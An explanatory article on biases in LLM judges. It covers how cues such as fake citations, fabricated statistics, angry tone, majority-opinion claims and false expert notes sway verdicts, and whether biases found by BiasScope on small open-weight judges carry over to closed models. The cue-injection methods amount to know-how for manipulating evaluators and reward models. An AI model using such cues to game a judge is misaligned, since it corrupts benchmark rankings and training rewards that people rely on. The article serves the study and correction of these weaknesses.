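# Do biases found in small open-weight judge models transfer to large closed models?

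## Language models as judges and why small models are used to test them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the output of other language models. It reads a question with one or more answers and returns a score or names the better answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive, on open-ended questions that have no single correct answer. Their GPT-4 judge agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

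Judges also react to features unrelated to an answer's quality, such as its length or its place in the prompt. Researchers call a systematic reaction of this kind a judge bias. Suppose a team uses a closed model as its judge, one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, and wants to find the judge's biases, including any that nobody has described yet. This takes many thousands of verdicts, which the team can afford only on a small open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The team then needs to know whether the biases it finds in the small model also affect the large closed model.

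### Pairs, scores and uses

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and returns a number. Comparing every pair of 10 models on one question takes 45 verdicts, and comparing every pair of 100 models takes 4,950. Single-answer grading needs only one score per model for each question, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss subtle differences between two answers and that its scores may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Including a reference solution in the prompt can help with both methods. On ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference.

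Bias tests mostly use pairs of answers because the correct verdict can be set in advance. The people who build the test set label the better answer "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The judge's error rate is the share of pairs on which it picks the rejected answer, and random guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

The most visible use of judges is scoring benchmarks. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, uses Google's closed Gemini 3.0 Pro as its judge because, in a pilot, that model's scores tracked those of human legal experts more closely than two rival models' scores did. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers also use judges to filter training data and to supply rewards during training. In these uses, a judge's bias can affect the model being trained as well as distort rankings. For example, a model trained on the verdicts of a judge that favors long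 answers may learn to be long-winded. Judges can also select one of several answers that a model drafts in response to a question.

Much of this work uses closed models. According to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 36 of 49 healthcare studies used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 used no other family. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) covers 33 papers and also reports that studies commonly rely on a single judge model, most often a GPT model.

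### One pair, one added cue

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of answers that illustrates a bias test in its simplest form. The question is whether the number of people in extreme poverty has risen, fallen or stayed the same over recent decades. Both answers correctly state that it has fallen. Answer A also explains why so many people believe otherwise, while Answer B adds World Bank figures showing a drop from 36.2% of the world's population in 1990 to 9.2% in 2017. The test set labels A as the better answer, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo also picks A, as the more comprehensive answer.

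The researchers then add a made-up web address to the end of B and change nothing else. GPT-3.5-Turbo now picks B. In its written explanation, it credits B with citing World Bank statistics, which were also in the original version.

The web address is the cue, the feature that a tester adds or changes to look for a bias. When Ye and colleagues used tone as the cue, rewriting a correct answer about dictionary order in an angry voice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the other answer, remarking that "the confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users". They also told GPT-4-Turbo that 70% of people believed the weaker of two answers was better, and it switched to that answer.

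A single flip is weak evidence of bias. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so a judge can change its verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Lai and colleagues define bias as a systematic, non-random tendency, so measuring it requires a control for random changes. For this control, Ye and colleagues collected each verdict twice with the same prompt, then a third time with the cue added. The consistency rate is the share of pairs on which the second verdict matches the first, and the robustness rate is the share on which the third matches the first. Subtracting the robustness rate from the consistency rate gives the excess, the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond those that change anyway.

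For made-up web addresses, their figures work out as follows.

| Judge | Verdicts changed with the cue | Verdicts changed on a plain repeat | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.0% | 9.4% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18.7% | 7.5% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 19.5% | 9.6% | 9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.6% | 8.5% | 3.1 |
| GLM-4 | 13.4% | 11.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.5% | 14.4% | 0.1 |

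GPT-4-Turbo changed about one verdict in seven both with and without the fake address, so that rate alone does not show a bias. The test used only 150 pairs, so a gap of a few points could be chance, and the bottom three rows show little sign of any effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 20-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. The measure counts flips toward and away from the answer with the fake address alike, so it gives the size of a reaction but not its direction.

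### The common biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor the answer in a particular position, often the first. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. A judge with authority bias gives credit for citations and famous names, whether or not they are real. Sentiment bias means that an answer's emotional tone affects the verdict, and bandwagon bias shifts the verdict toward whatever the prompt presents as the majority view. Self-preference, or self-enhancement, is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than others would.

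Zheng and colleagues made some of the earliest measurements of bias in judge models. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and the first Claude model in 24%. To test for length bias, they padded 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude rated the padded answer as better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues reached no conclusion about self-preference, however, because the data were limited and a model's own answers may actually differ in quality from others.

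A simple remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. Self-preference is harder to rule out because the strongest judges are often among the models being evaluated. In the clinical benchmark *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a set of models that included itself. When Claude Opus 4.7 regraded three frontier models as a check, GPT-5.4's diagnosis score fell only from 64.1 to 63.5.

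Newer models have replaced those of 2023, but the biases persist. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports position bias, verbosity bias and self-enhancement in judges that handle images as well as text.

### From a fixed list to a search

Ye and colleagues turned this scattered work into a standard test called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). They gathered twelve biases, partly from earlier papers, and wrote a method for injecting each one. For some biases, another language model rewrites an answer to make it longer or angrier or to add references, with instructions not to change its substance. For others, the method adds a line to the judge's instructions, such as the claim about majority opinion. They tested six judges for these biases. Only one, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was open-weight, and at 72 billion parameters it was not small.

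Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust judge overall, but no judge was best on every test. On emotional rewrites, the oldest model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, kept 80% of its verdicts, while GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept about 65%. Cues also had a larger effect when the two answers were close in quality, which makes sense because a small influence is enough to change a close decision.

At least one of the twelve entries, "fallacy oversight", is not a bias in the strict sense. It tests whether a judge notices that the reasoning in an answer has become nonsensical, and a good judge should react to that.

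The larger limit of a fixed list is that researchers can use it to test only for biases they already suspect, such as a bias against angry answers. Lai and colleagues argue that unlisted biases may matter more for a judge's reliability than the known ones, and that people cannot find them by hand at scale. They propose an automated search instead, in which a language model suggests candidate biases.

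Searching for new biases takes far more verdicts than testing a checklist of known ones. It requires collecting the judge's mistakes, deriving candidate biases from them, and testing every candidate on a full set of test pairs, though many turn out not to be biases. Testing fifty candidates on 620 pairs alone takes 31,000 verdicts. Lai and colleagues called the full procedure prohibitively expensive on closed models and ran it on small open-weight ones.

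### RewardBench and JudgeBench

They needed two sets of test pairs, one in which to look for biases and one on which to check them.

They used RewardBench for this step. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built it in *RewardBench* to test reward models, which score answers during training. It holds 2,985 triplets, each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer that people have verified. Of these, 358 are ordinary chat, mostly pairing a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Another 456 are harder chat, including some where an answer looks good but responds to a slightly different request. In the 740 safety items, the chosen answer refuses dangerous requests and properly answers those that only sound dangerous. The remaining 1,431 test reasoning by pairing correct math or code with flawed versions.

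That variety makes RewardBench suitable for a search, but it has held up less well as a measure of reward model quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found in its experiments that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results in subsequent training.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test whether a judge can tell a correct response from an incorrect one. They started with difficult questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o, a strong model, and graded them automatically. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. A second model helped them discard responses that had failed the automatic check only because of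 formatting. Both responses in a pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style and the judge has to find the actual mistake. This procedure produced 350 pairs, and repeating it with responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 270, for the total of 620 that Lai and colleagues use.

The objective labels matter for bias testing because adding text to a wrong sum does not make it right, unless the rewrite accidentally corrects it. When people chose the better answer by taste, a longer version of the losing answer might really be an improvement.

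Tan and colleagues show each pair in both orders and count inconsistent verdicts as errors. GPT-4o scored between 51% and 57% under this rule in 2024, depending on the prompt. Frontier judges have since come close to solving the test. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the 350 GPT-4o pairs in a single order in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, and both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.1% right. The open-weight Qwen3-32B got 66.9% without a chain of thought. The gap was much narrower on a sample of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, where GPT-6 Astra got 92.5% and Qwen3-32B got 87.5%. So a small judge can seem a reasonable substitute for a large one on everyday preferences but a poor one when the verdict depends on reasoning.

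### What open weights allow

Anyone with a model's weights can freeze the version, fix the random seed and rerun the same test a year later. They can also read the probabilities behind each verdict, or retrain the judge on the biases they find. They do not depend on a hosting service. When the service Li and colleagues used no longer offered two Qwen models, they downloaded the official files and ran the models on their own machines.

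Researchers pay for every verdict from a closed judge, and the price can be far higher than for an open-weight one. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 100 times as much per proof as the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. A closed judge can also become unavailable during a study. In the experiments for *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 items, and the researchers dropped it from their main analysis of those items.

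Closed models have other drawbacks that are harder to notice. Li and colleagues studied JEV, a hosted typed decision model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. It also returns a confidence value, but its owner does not publish the formula. Between two rounds of data collection, 7 of JEV's 350 JudgeBench verdicts changed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such changes come from the model or from another part of the service.

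These are good reasons to search on a small open model, but they are not evidence that its biases match those of the closed judge. Qwen3-32B and GPT-6 differ in size, training data and developer, and any of these differences could change which cues affect their judgments. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned to one provider's judge may fail on another's.

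## What it means for a bias to transfer

Lai and colleagues concluded that their search on small models is "capable of uncovering biases relevant to closed-source models". The word "relevant" leaves open how much the two kinds of judge have in common. Suppose a cue sways the proxy judge, the small model on which a team runs its search. The frontier judge, the large model whose verdicts the team needs, may share this bias in up to four respects:

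- Existence: the cue also changes the frontier judge's verdicts, by more than chance.
- Direction: the cue pulls both judges toward the answer that carries it, or pushes both away.
- Size: the cue changes a similar share of verdicts in both judges.
- Items: the cue changes the verdicts on the same pairs of answers.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

### How the four claims come apart

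Made-up citations bias some judges in opposite directions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026) added them to the worse of two answers and measured an excess of 13 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved toward the cited answer, while GPT-4o moved away from it. A team that found the bias on GPT-3.5 Turbo and then told GPT-4o to distrust citations could increase GPT-4o's bias against cited answers.

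Judges can also share a bias but differ greatly in its strength. In one test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), both answers came from the same model and carried irrelevant labels. The labels shifted a Mistral judge's verdicts by 49 points toward the answer they favored, and a Llama judge's by 18. A team that used Mistral as a proxy for Llama would correctly expect the bias but overestimate its strength.

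Even two biases of equal size need not affect the same items. A cue could flip ten out of 100 verdicts in each judge without flipping any of the same ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that had tools for checking whether another AI agent had completed its task. A false note told them that an expert had already settled the question. The note misled two Claude judges and two open-weight judges about equally often. However, the Claude judges were misled more often when they had investigated for longer, while the open-weight judges were misled more often when they had investigated less. The correlations are weak, between 0.12 and 0.27 in absolute size, and each judge chose how long to investigate, so this is only a hint that the note affected different cases.

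For a benchmark ranking, a team mostly needs the small judge's bias to match the frontier judge's in direction and size. If the team wants to use the small judge to pick which of the frontier judge's verdicts to recheck, the bias needs to affect the same items in both judges.

Two judges can fail on the same items for different reasons. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people, illustrates this with Quicksort and Mergesort, sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same list. Brown and colleagues found that in 67–75% of the Claude judges' harmful flips, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The smaller judges also often made up evidence or stopped looking too early, so a fix for one group might do little for the other.

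### Coverage

The four claims all start from a bias that the proxy search has found. A team also wants to know what the search missed, and this calls for a different fraction:

transfer rate = (proxy findings that the frontier judge shares) / (all proxy findings)

coverage = (proxy findings that the frontier judge shares) / (all biases of the frontier judge)

If a search finds eight biases on the proxy, and the frontier judge has those eight among 40 in total, the transfer rate is 100% but coverage is 20%. Retesting proxy findings on frontier judges gives only the transfer rate, however many judges a study includes. Estimating coverage requires biases from another source, such as a search on the frontier judge itself.

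A weak proxy can miss biases because it guesses. On coding questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the wrong answer in 54.5% of pairs before Lai and colleagues added cues and in 54.1% afterward. They explain that the task was too hard for the model, so its verdicts were already close to random and the cues could do little to change its error rate. Such a judge could not show a bias that depends on understanding the code.

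### Error rate, robustness and excess

Lai and colleagues measure a bias by how much the judge's error rate changes after a language model rewrites every rejected answer in the original pairs to include the cue. A rise means that the cue makes the judge choose the answer containing it more often. But the change is a net figure. If a cue turns 40 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 40 wrong verdicts into correct ones, the error rate stays the same although 80 verdicts have changed.

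The excess counts changes in both directions. In symbols, it is

E = CR − RR

where CR is the consistency rate, measured on a plain repeat, and RR is the robustness rate, measured with the cue. Ye and colleagues list the two rates side by side without subtracting. The subtraction matters most when the judges differ in how steady they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proxy judge changes 25% of its verdicts with a cue and 20% on a plain repeat, while a frontier judge changes 8% and 1%. By RR alone, the proxy looks three times as biased. Its excess is 5 points, however, and the frontier judge's is 7.

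The excess errs on the side of caution. Lukassen and colleagues work through the case of a judge that changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and a cue that changes 20. Chance also hits about 2 of those 20 and turns them back, and it changes about 8 of the other 80. This leaves 26 changed verdicts with the cue against 10 on a repeat, an excess of 16 points instead of 20. If the cue changes a share q of the verdicts and chance acts independently of it,

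E = q(2CR − 1)

So the excess never overstates a cue's effect, provided that chance changes verdicts as often on the altered prompts as on repeats. But it can distort comparisons of effect size between judges. The same 20-point effect would give an excess of 19.6 points in a judge that repeats 99% of its verdicts, so noise can account for part of a gap between the proxy and the frontier judge.

The excess does not show direction, so a transfer test also needs to measure the change in the share of verdicts that go to the answer with the cue. This change is what distinguishes GPT-3.5 Turbo from GPT-4o in the citation test.

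For shared items, researchers can borrow a measure called error consistency, which Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. It normally compares which items two classifiers get wrong, but the formula works equally well for flipped verdicts:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which both judges flip or neither does, and p_exp is the share expected from two unrelated judges with the same flip rates. Unrelated judges score 0 and identical ones score 1.

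Klein and colleagues warn that κ cannot be high when the two rates are far apart. Suppose a cue flips 40 of 100 verdicts in the proxy and 10 in the frontier judge, and all 10 are among the 40. The judges agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 58% by chance, so κ is only 0.29, even though the proxy flips on every pair where the frontier judge does. It is clearer in such a case to report that the frontier judge flips on 25% of the pairs where the proxy flips and on none of the others. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items.

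### How large an effect counts

Lai and colleagues accept a candidate bias if the error rate rises at all. Almost any rewrite changes a few verdicts in one direction or the other, so a harmless cue would pass this test nearly half the time. On Qwen3-8B, the candidate "moral licensing" passed because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%. The error rate on the unaltered pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from one round of the search to the next.

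A significance test filters out such cases but lets through effects too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues therefore set a smallest effect of interest of 0.05, or 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. They call a reaction a bias only if the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above this margin. If the whole interval lies below it, they record no bias, and otherwise the result is unclear. In their tests of typed decision models, 81 of 88 results were statistically significant, but only 43 counted as biases. Because 0.05 is a judgment call, they also report counts for 0.02 and 0.10.

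The "unclear" category is important for claims about transfer because a test that finds no effect in the frontier judge may simply have been too small. Suppose a cue changes 14% of verdicts on 620 pairs, while a repeat changes 9%. If the two kinds of change are unrelated, the interval around the 5-point excess runs from about 1.5 to 8.5 points, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a bias of at least 5 points.

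Paired tests make good use of a limited number of items because they compare each item with itself. The permutation test that Lukassen and colleagues use starts by assuming that the cue has no effect. Under that assumption, the verdict with the cue is just another repeat, so the labels on an item's verdicts are interchangeable. The test shuffles these labels within each item 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data give an excess at least as large as the real one.

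To compare two judges, the test instead shuffles which judge gave which answer. This direct comparison is needed because a significant result on the proxy and a non-significant one on the frontier judge do not show that the two judges differ.

### What a sound comparison needs

In a sound transfer test, both judges see the same pairs, word for word, with and without the cue. If a language model wrote new versions for each judge, a difference in verdicts could come from the text. Each judge also needs to evaluate each item several times, because its verdict can vary between runs. Brown and colleagues collected three verdicts per item without the cue and three with it, then compared the majorities. If a judge departs from its usual verdict on an item 10% of the time, the majority of three verdicts departs from it only 2.8% of the time.

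The cue should appear on the better answer in some trials and on the worse answer in others. If it appears only on the worse answer, a judge biased against the cue looks robust, or even unusually accurate.

The test also needs a control rewrite, because a language model that adds a cue changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem on a reward model in *RATE*. They added typos only to movie reviews that started with a vowel. Then they had GPT-4o switch whether each review started with a vowel, which should not affect the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it lost its opening vowel, which wrongly suggests that opening vowels lower the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives the correct effect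 of zero. The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that these simply add to the score.

For a judge, the control can be a rewrite made under the same instructions but without the cue. Using the robustness rate for that rewrite in place of CR when calculating the excess removes the effects of both rewriting and chance. If the cue is an added note, the control is a neutral note. Lukassen and colleagues attached notes naming the source of an answer, and typed decision models changed no more verdicts when the note named, for example, a refugee than when it named a software engineer.

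Finally, the comparison has to report each bias separately. *Judging the Judges* recommends auditing each model for its own biases instead of relying on assumptions about a whole category. Lai and colleagues base their conclusion about closed models on JudgeBench-Pro, a test set that mixes ten biases, and an average over them can mislead. All numbers in the following example are invented. A search on a proxy judge has found ten biases, and the team tests each cue on 100 pairs. The table shows the rise in the error rate in percentage points.

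| Cue (invented) | Proxy judge | Frontier judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fake statistics | 12 | 45 |
| Flattery of the reader | 8 | 35 |
| Each of eight other cues | 10 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 10 | 8 |

Only two of the proxy's ten biases transfer to the frontier judge, a transfer rate of 20%, and both are about four times as large in the frontier judge as in the proxy. Averaged across all ten, however, most of the proxy's bias appears to carry over. If the frontier judge made 200 errors on the 1,000 original pairs, it now makes 280, and a paired test on the pooled data would find a clear effect, even though all 80 additional errors come from two cues. A team that wrote safeguards against all ten biases would waste most of its effort.

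Now suppose a separate search on the frontier judge finds six more biases, none of which the proxy has. The numbers in the table would stay the same, but the proxy search would have found two of the frontier judge's eight biases, so coverage would be 25%.

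## How BiasScope finds biases with small judges

BiasScope alternates between discovery and validation. In the discovery phase, a larger language model, the teacher, suggests biases that could explain a small judge's mistakes on RewardBench. In the validation phase, BiasScope tests the judge for each suggested bias on the 620 pairs of JudgeBench. Lai and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher and seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

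### The search loop

The search starts from a library of seven known biases, all of which are among the twelve biases of Ye and colleagues. Five of them are length, position, authority and sentiment bias, and fallacy oversight. The sixth is "compassion fade", in which the judge changes its verdict when the prompt names a well-known model as the source of an answer. The seventh is "refinement-aware bias", in which the judge changes its verdict when it is told that someone has revised the answer. Some of the seven fit the method poorly. Position bias, for example, depends on where an answer appears in the prompt, and rewriting the answer can't change that.

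One round of the search has six steps:

1. For each RewardBench pair, the program draws a bias from the library, and the teacher rewrites the rejected answer to reflect it. The teacher's instructions are to keep the final result word for word, to keep the length about the same unless the bias concerns length, and never to mention the bias.
2. The judge reads the question and both answers, writes out its reasoning and picks the answer that is "more helpful/accurate".
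3. Where the judge has picked the rejected answer, the program asks it to explain the choice in more detail, without revealing that the choice was wrong. Lai and colleagues expect a judge that elaborates on a faulty argument to make further mistakes, which expose the bias more clearly.
4. The teacher reads the pair, the verdict and both explanations, and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. If so, it supplies a name and a definition.
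5. The teacher compares each new bias with the library and discards it if a very similar one is already there.
6. For each remaining candidate, the teacher rewrites the rejected answers in JudgeBench, and the judge evaluates the new pairs. The candidate joins the library if the judge's error rate is higher than on the original pairs.

Let B_t be the library at the start of round t and C_t the candidates that remain after step 5. The update rule is

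B_(t+1) = B_t ∪ {b in C_t : Err(D_b) > Err(D)}

where D is the original set of JudgeBench pairs, D_b is the same set rewritten for bias b, and Err is the error rate. The next round draws on the larger library. The search ends when a round adds nothing, or after four rounds. For Qwen3-8B, the first three rounds added nine, four and one biases, and the fourth added none.

### One candidate from start to finish

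Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the feeling that a good deed entitles a person to a bad one. BiasScope added this bias to the Qwen3-8B library based on an example in which a user asked for help creating fake news. The judge favored an answer that gave detailed instructions along with ethical warnings. The teacher labeled this moral licensing, on the grounds that the warnings might give the user "a sense of moral justification" for going ahead.

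This diagnosis describes a possible effect on the user and does not explain the judge's choice. A simpler explanation is that the judge valued detail over caution, which the teacher proposed separately as "information bias" and "action bias". The merging step still kept moral licensing as a new entry. The teacher then had to write moral licensing into wrong answers to JudgeBench's questions on mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, where it is hard to imagine what it would look like.

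The candidate passed because the error rate rose by 0.4 points, to 37.1%. These figures are consistent with 227 errors on 618 pairs before the rewrite, when two pairs lacked a usable verdict, and 230 errors on 620 pairs after it. The judge made four more errors on reasoning questions and one fewer on coding questions.

Other entries suggest that the teacher sometimes mistakes an ordinary error, or even a sound judgment, for a bias. For example, "numerical bias" is a tendency to get calculations wrong. In another run, the teacher labeled Mistral-7B's assumption that a pufferfish lacks the qualities needed for public office as "speciesism." Strong models are also unreliable at identifying biases. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify known biases, both recognized distraction by irrelevant details every time but fallacy oversight only about half the time.

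The pufferfish case comes from a test of how much the starting library matters. Lai and colleagues replaced its seven biases with five social ones, such as gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round on three judges. The search still found mostly biases about detail, complexity and explanation, so the starting library does not seem to determine the result. The search also rediscovered length bias in all three judges, but the teacher's instructions use length bias as their worked example, which weakens this evidence.

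Because the teacher relies on the judge's explanations, it can miss influences that the judge never mentions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes an automated search for such unmentioned influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The model that proposes possible biases sees only the inputs, not the decision-maker's reasoning. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

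### Results for the seven judges

| Judge | Developer | Accepted biases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Alibaba | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI | 41 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Meta | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 19 |
| InternLM3-8B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 14 |

The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The 14 biases of Qwen3-8B include length bias, which was already in the starting library.

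Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges yield fewer biases, and the count does fall as Qwen2.5 models get larger. But a judge that makes more mistakes also gives the teacher more examples in which to look for biases. LLaMA-3.1-8B picked the rejected answer in 46.4% of rewritten RewardBench pairs, which gave the teacher almost 1,400 mistakes to diagnose.

The number of biases found also grows with the size of the dataset, even when the judge stays the same. Lai and colleagues ran a single round on parts of RM-Bench, which has about 9,000 pairs. Using all of the data instead of a quarter raised the count from 12 to 27 for Mistral-7B, from 11 to 21 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 14 to 22 for Qwen2.5-7B. They take this as a sign that larger datasets reveal more of a judge's biases. The count therefore partly reflects how extensive the search was.

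The next table gives error rates on JudgeBench for three of the judges, first on the original pairs and then on the pairs rewritten for the accepted biases. For Qwen3-8B, the second figure is the average over its 14 biases.

| Subject | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 52.4% → 61.5% | 49.0% → 56.3% | 39.7% → 45.6% |
| Knowledge | 46.9% → 53.6% | 49.0% → 51.6% | 39.9% → 44.7% |
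| Mathematics | 26.6% → 42.3% | 27.7% → 40.4% | 27.9% → 30.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.7% → 53.7% | 41.6% → 43.3% | 35.8% → 46.8% |
| All pairs | 42.3% → 52.5% | 43.4% → 48.1% | 36.7% → 42.7% |

Lai and colleagues write that biases do the most damage in simple subjects. This holds for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose error rates were lowest in mathematics at first and then rose the most there. Qwen3-8B also started with its lowest error rate in mathematics, but that rate rose less than its rates in other subjects.

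As Qwen2.5-1.5B's coding results showed, a judge with an error rate near 50% can hide a bias because it mostly guesses. Suppose a judge guesses on a share g of the pairs, whatever the answers look like, and a cue raises its error rate by d on the others. The overall rise is then

rise = (1 − g) × d

If the judge guesses on 80% of the pairs, a 10-point effect on the rest shrinks to 2 points overall.

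But a judge with a 50% error rate may be following a consistent rule rather than guessing. For example, a judge that always picks the longer program will be wrong about half the time if length is unrelated to correctness, and lengthening the wrong program can still mislead it. LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate on coding questions started at 52.4% and still rose by 9 points.

### Checks on the rewritten answers

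If a rewrite accidentally corrects a wrong answer, the judge may be right to pick it. Lai and colleagues therefore used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to check whether the two answers in each pair reached the same result. The results matched in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and 157 of 1,838 rewritten pairs (8.5%), so rewriting made roughly 2% of the wrong answers correct.

Lai and colleagues dismiss this as far smaller than the changes in error rate. That is true of the averages above, but some accepted biases had much smaller effects. When both answers are correct, a judge that picks at random will choose the "rejected" one half the time, compared with Qwen3-8B's usual error rate of 37%. If both answers are correct in 2% of the pairs, random picking adds about 0.3 points to the error rate, and always picking the rewritten answer adds about 1.3 points. Accidental corrections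 alone could therefore explain Qwen3-8B's rises of 0.4 points for moral licensing and 0.8 points for "stereotype bias".

This check also covers only the final result. The teacher may change the reasoning behind that result, which can leave a wrong answer better argued than before. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a stricter approach. For four of its seven biases, a fixed template adds the cue without changing the answer. For the other three, a language model rewrites the answer, and human raters saw no measurable difference in quality.

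Lai and colleagues also tested whether the judges simply preferred longer answers. They shortened the rewritten answers to about their original length and repeated the test on RewardBench. The table shows error rates, with the average length of the rejected answers in tokens (words or parts of words) in parentheses.

| Rejected answers | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% (183) | 34.7% (210) |
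| Rewritten for various biases | 46.4% (241) | 54.7% (276) |
| Rewritten for various biases, then cut | 27.9% (170) | 36.1% (196) |
| Rewritten for length bias | 58.5% (375) | 65.7% (426) |
| Rewritten for length bias, then cut | 24.6% (175) | 29.9% (199) |

Despite its instructions, the teacher model made the answers for various biases over 30% longer. Shortening these answers reduced the rise in the error rate from 21.5 to 3.0 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 20.0 to 1.4 points for Mistral-7B. Lai and colleagues stress that some of the rise remained and conclude that the biased content caused it, but about nine-tenths of the rise disappeared with the extra text.

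The cut probably exaggerates the role of length, because it removes the ends of answers and any cues they contain. The answers rewritten for length bias give a rough idea of how much this matters, since after the cut they fooled the judges less often than the originals did. Compared with these shortened answers, the other rewrites raised the error rate by 3.3 and 6.2 points. Even on this more generous comparison, most of the effect depended on the added text.

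In another check, Lai and colleagues replaced the teacher. They expected a weaker teacher to introduce more spurious biases. The table shows the number of accepted biases and the error rate on the rewritten JudgeBench pairs.

| Teacher | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 biases, 47.7% | 17 biases, 50.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19 biases, 53.8% | 19 biases, 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29 biases, 52.5% | 27 biases, 48.1% |

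The smaller GPT-OSS model found fewer biases than the larger one, and Lai and colleagues infer from this that stronger teachers "reveal more real biases". However, Qwen2.5-72B found the most biases for both judges but raised their error rates less than GPT-OSS-120B did. A stronger teacher may also just write more convincing wrong answers. Only a control rewrite without the cue could separate the two explanations.

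The best evidence that the search finds real biases comes from a training experiment. Lai and colleagues trained two judges on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answer pairs, using a method that teaches a model to prefer the chosen answer. Training on the original pairs raised Mistral-7B's error rate on RewardBench from 14.3% to 20.6%, while training on pairs into which the teacher had written the discovered biases instead lowered it to 13.3%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the original pairs raised the error rate from 21.5% to 23.2%, and the altered ones lowered it to 20.3%. The altered data clearly helped, but the experiment used whole libraries of biases, so it does not show which individual biases are real.

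### Testing the acceptance rule

A standard alternative to accepting any rise in the error rate is McNemar's test for paired verdicts. Let b be the number of pairs on which the judge was right before the rewrite and wrong after it, and c the number on which it was wrong before and right after. If the cue has no effect, b and c should differ only by chance, and the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

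A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. BiasScope needs only b > c.

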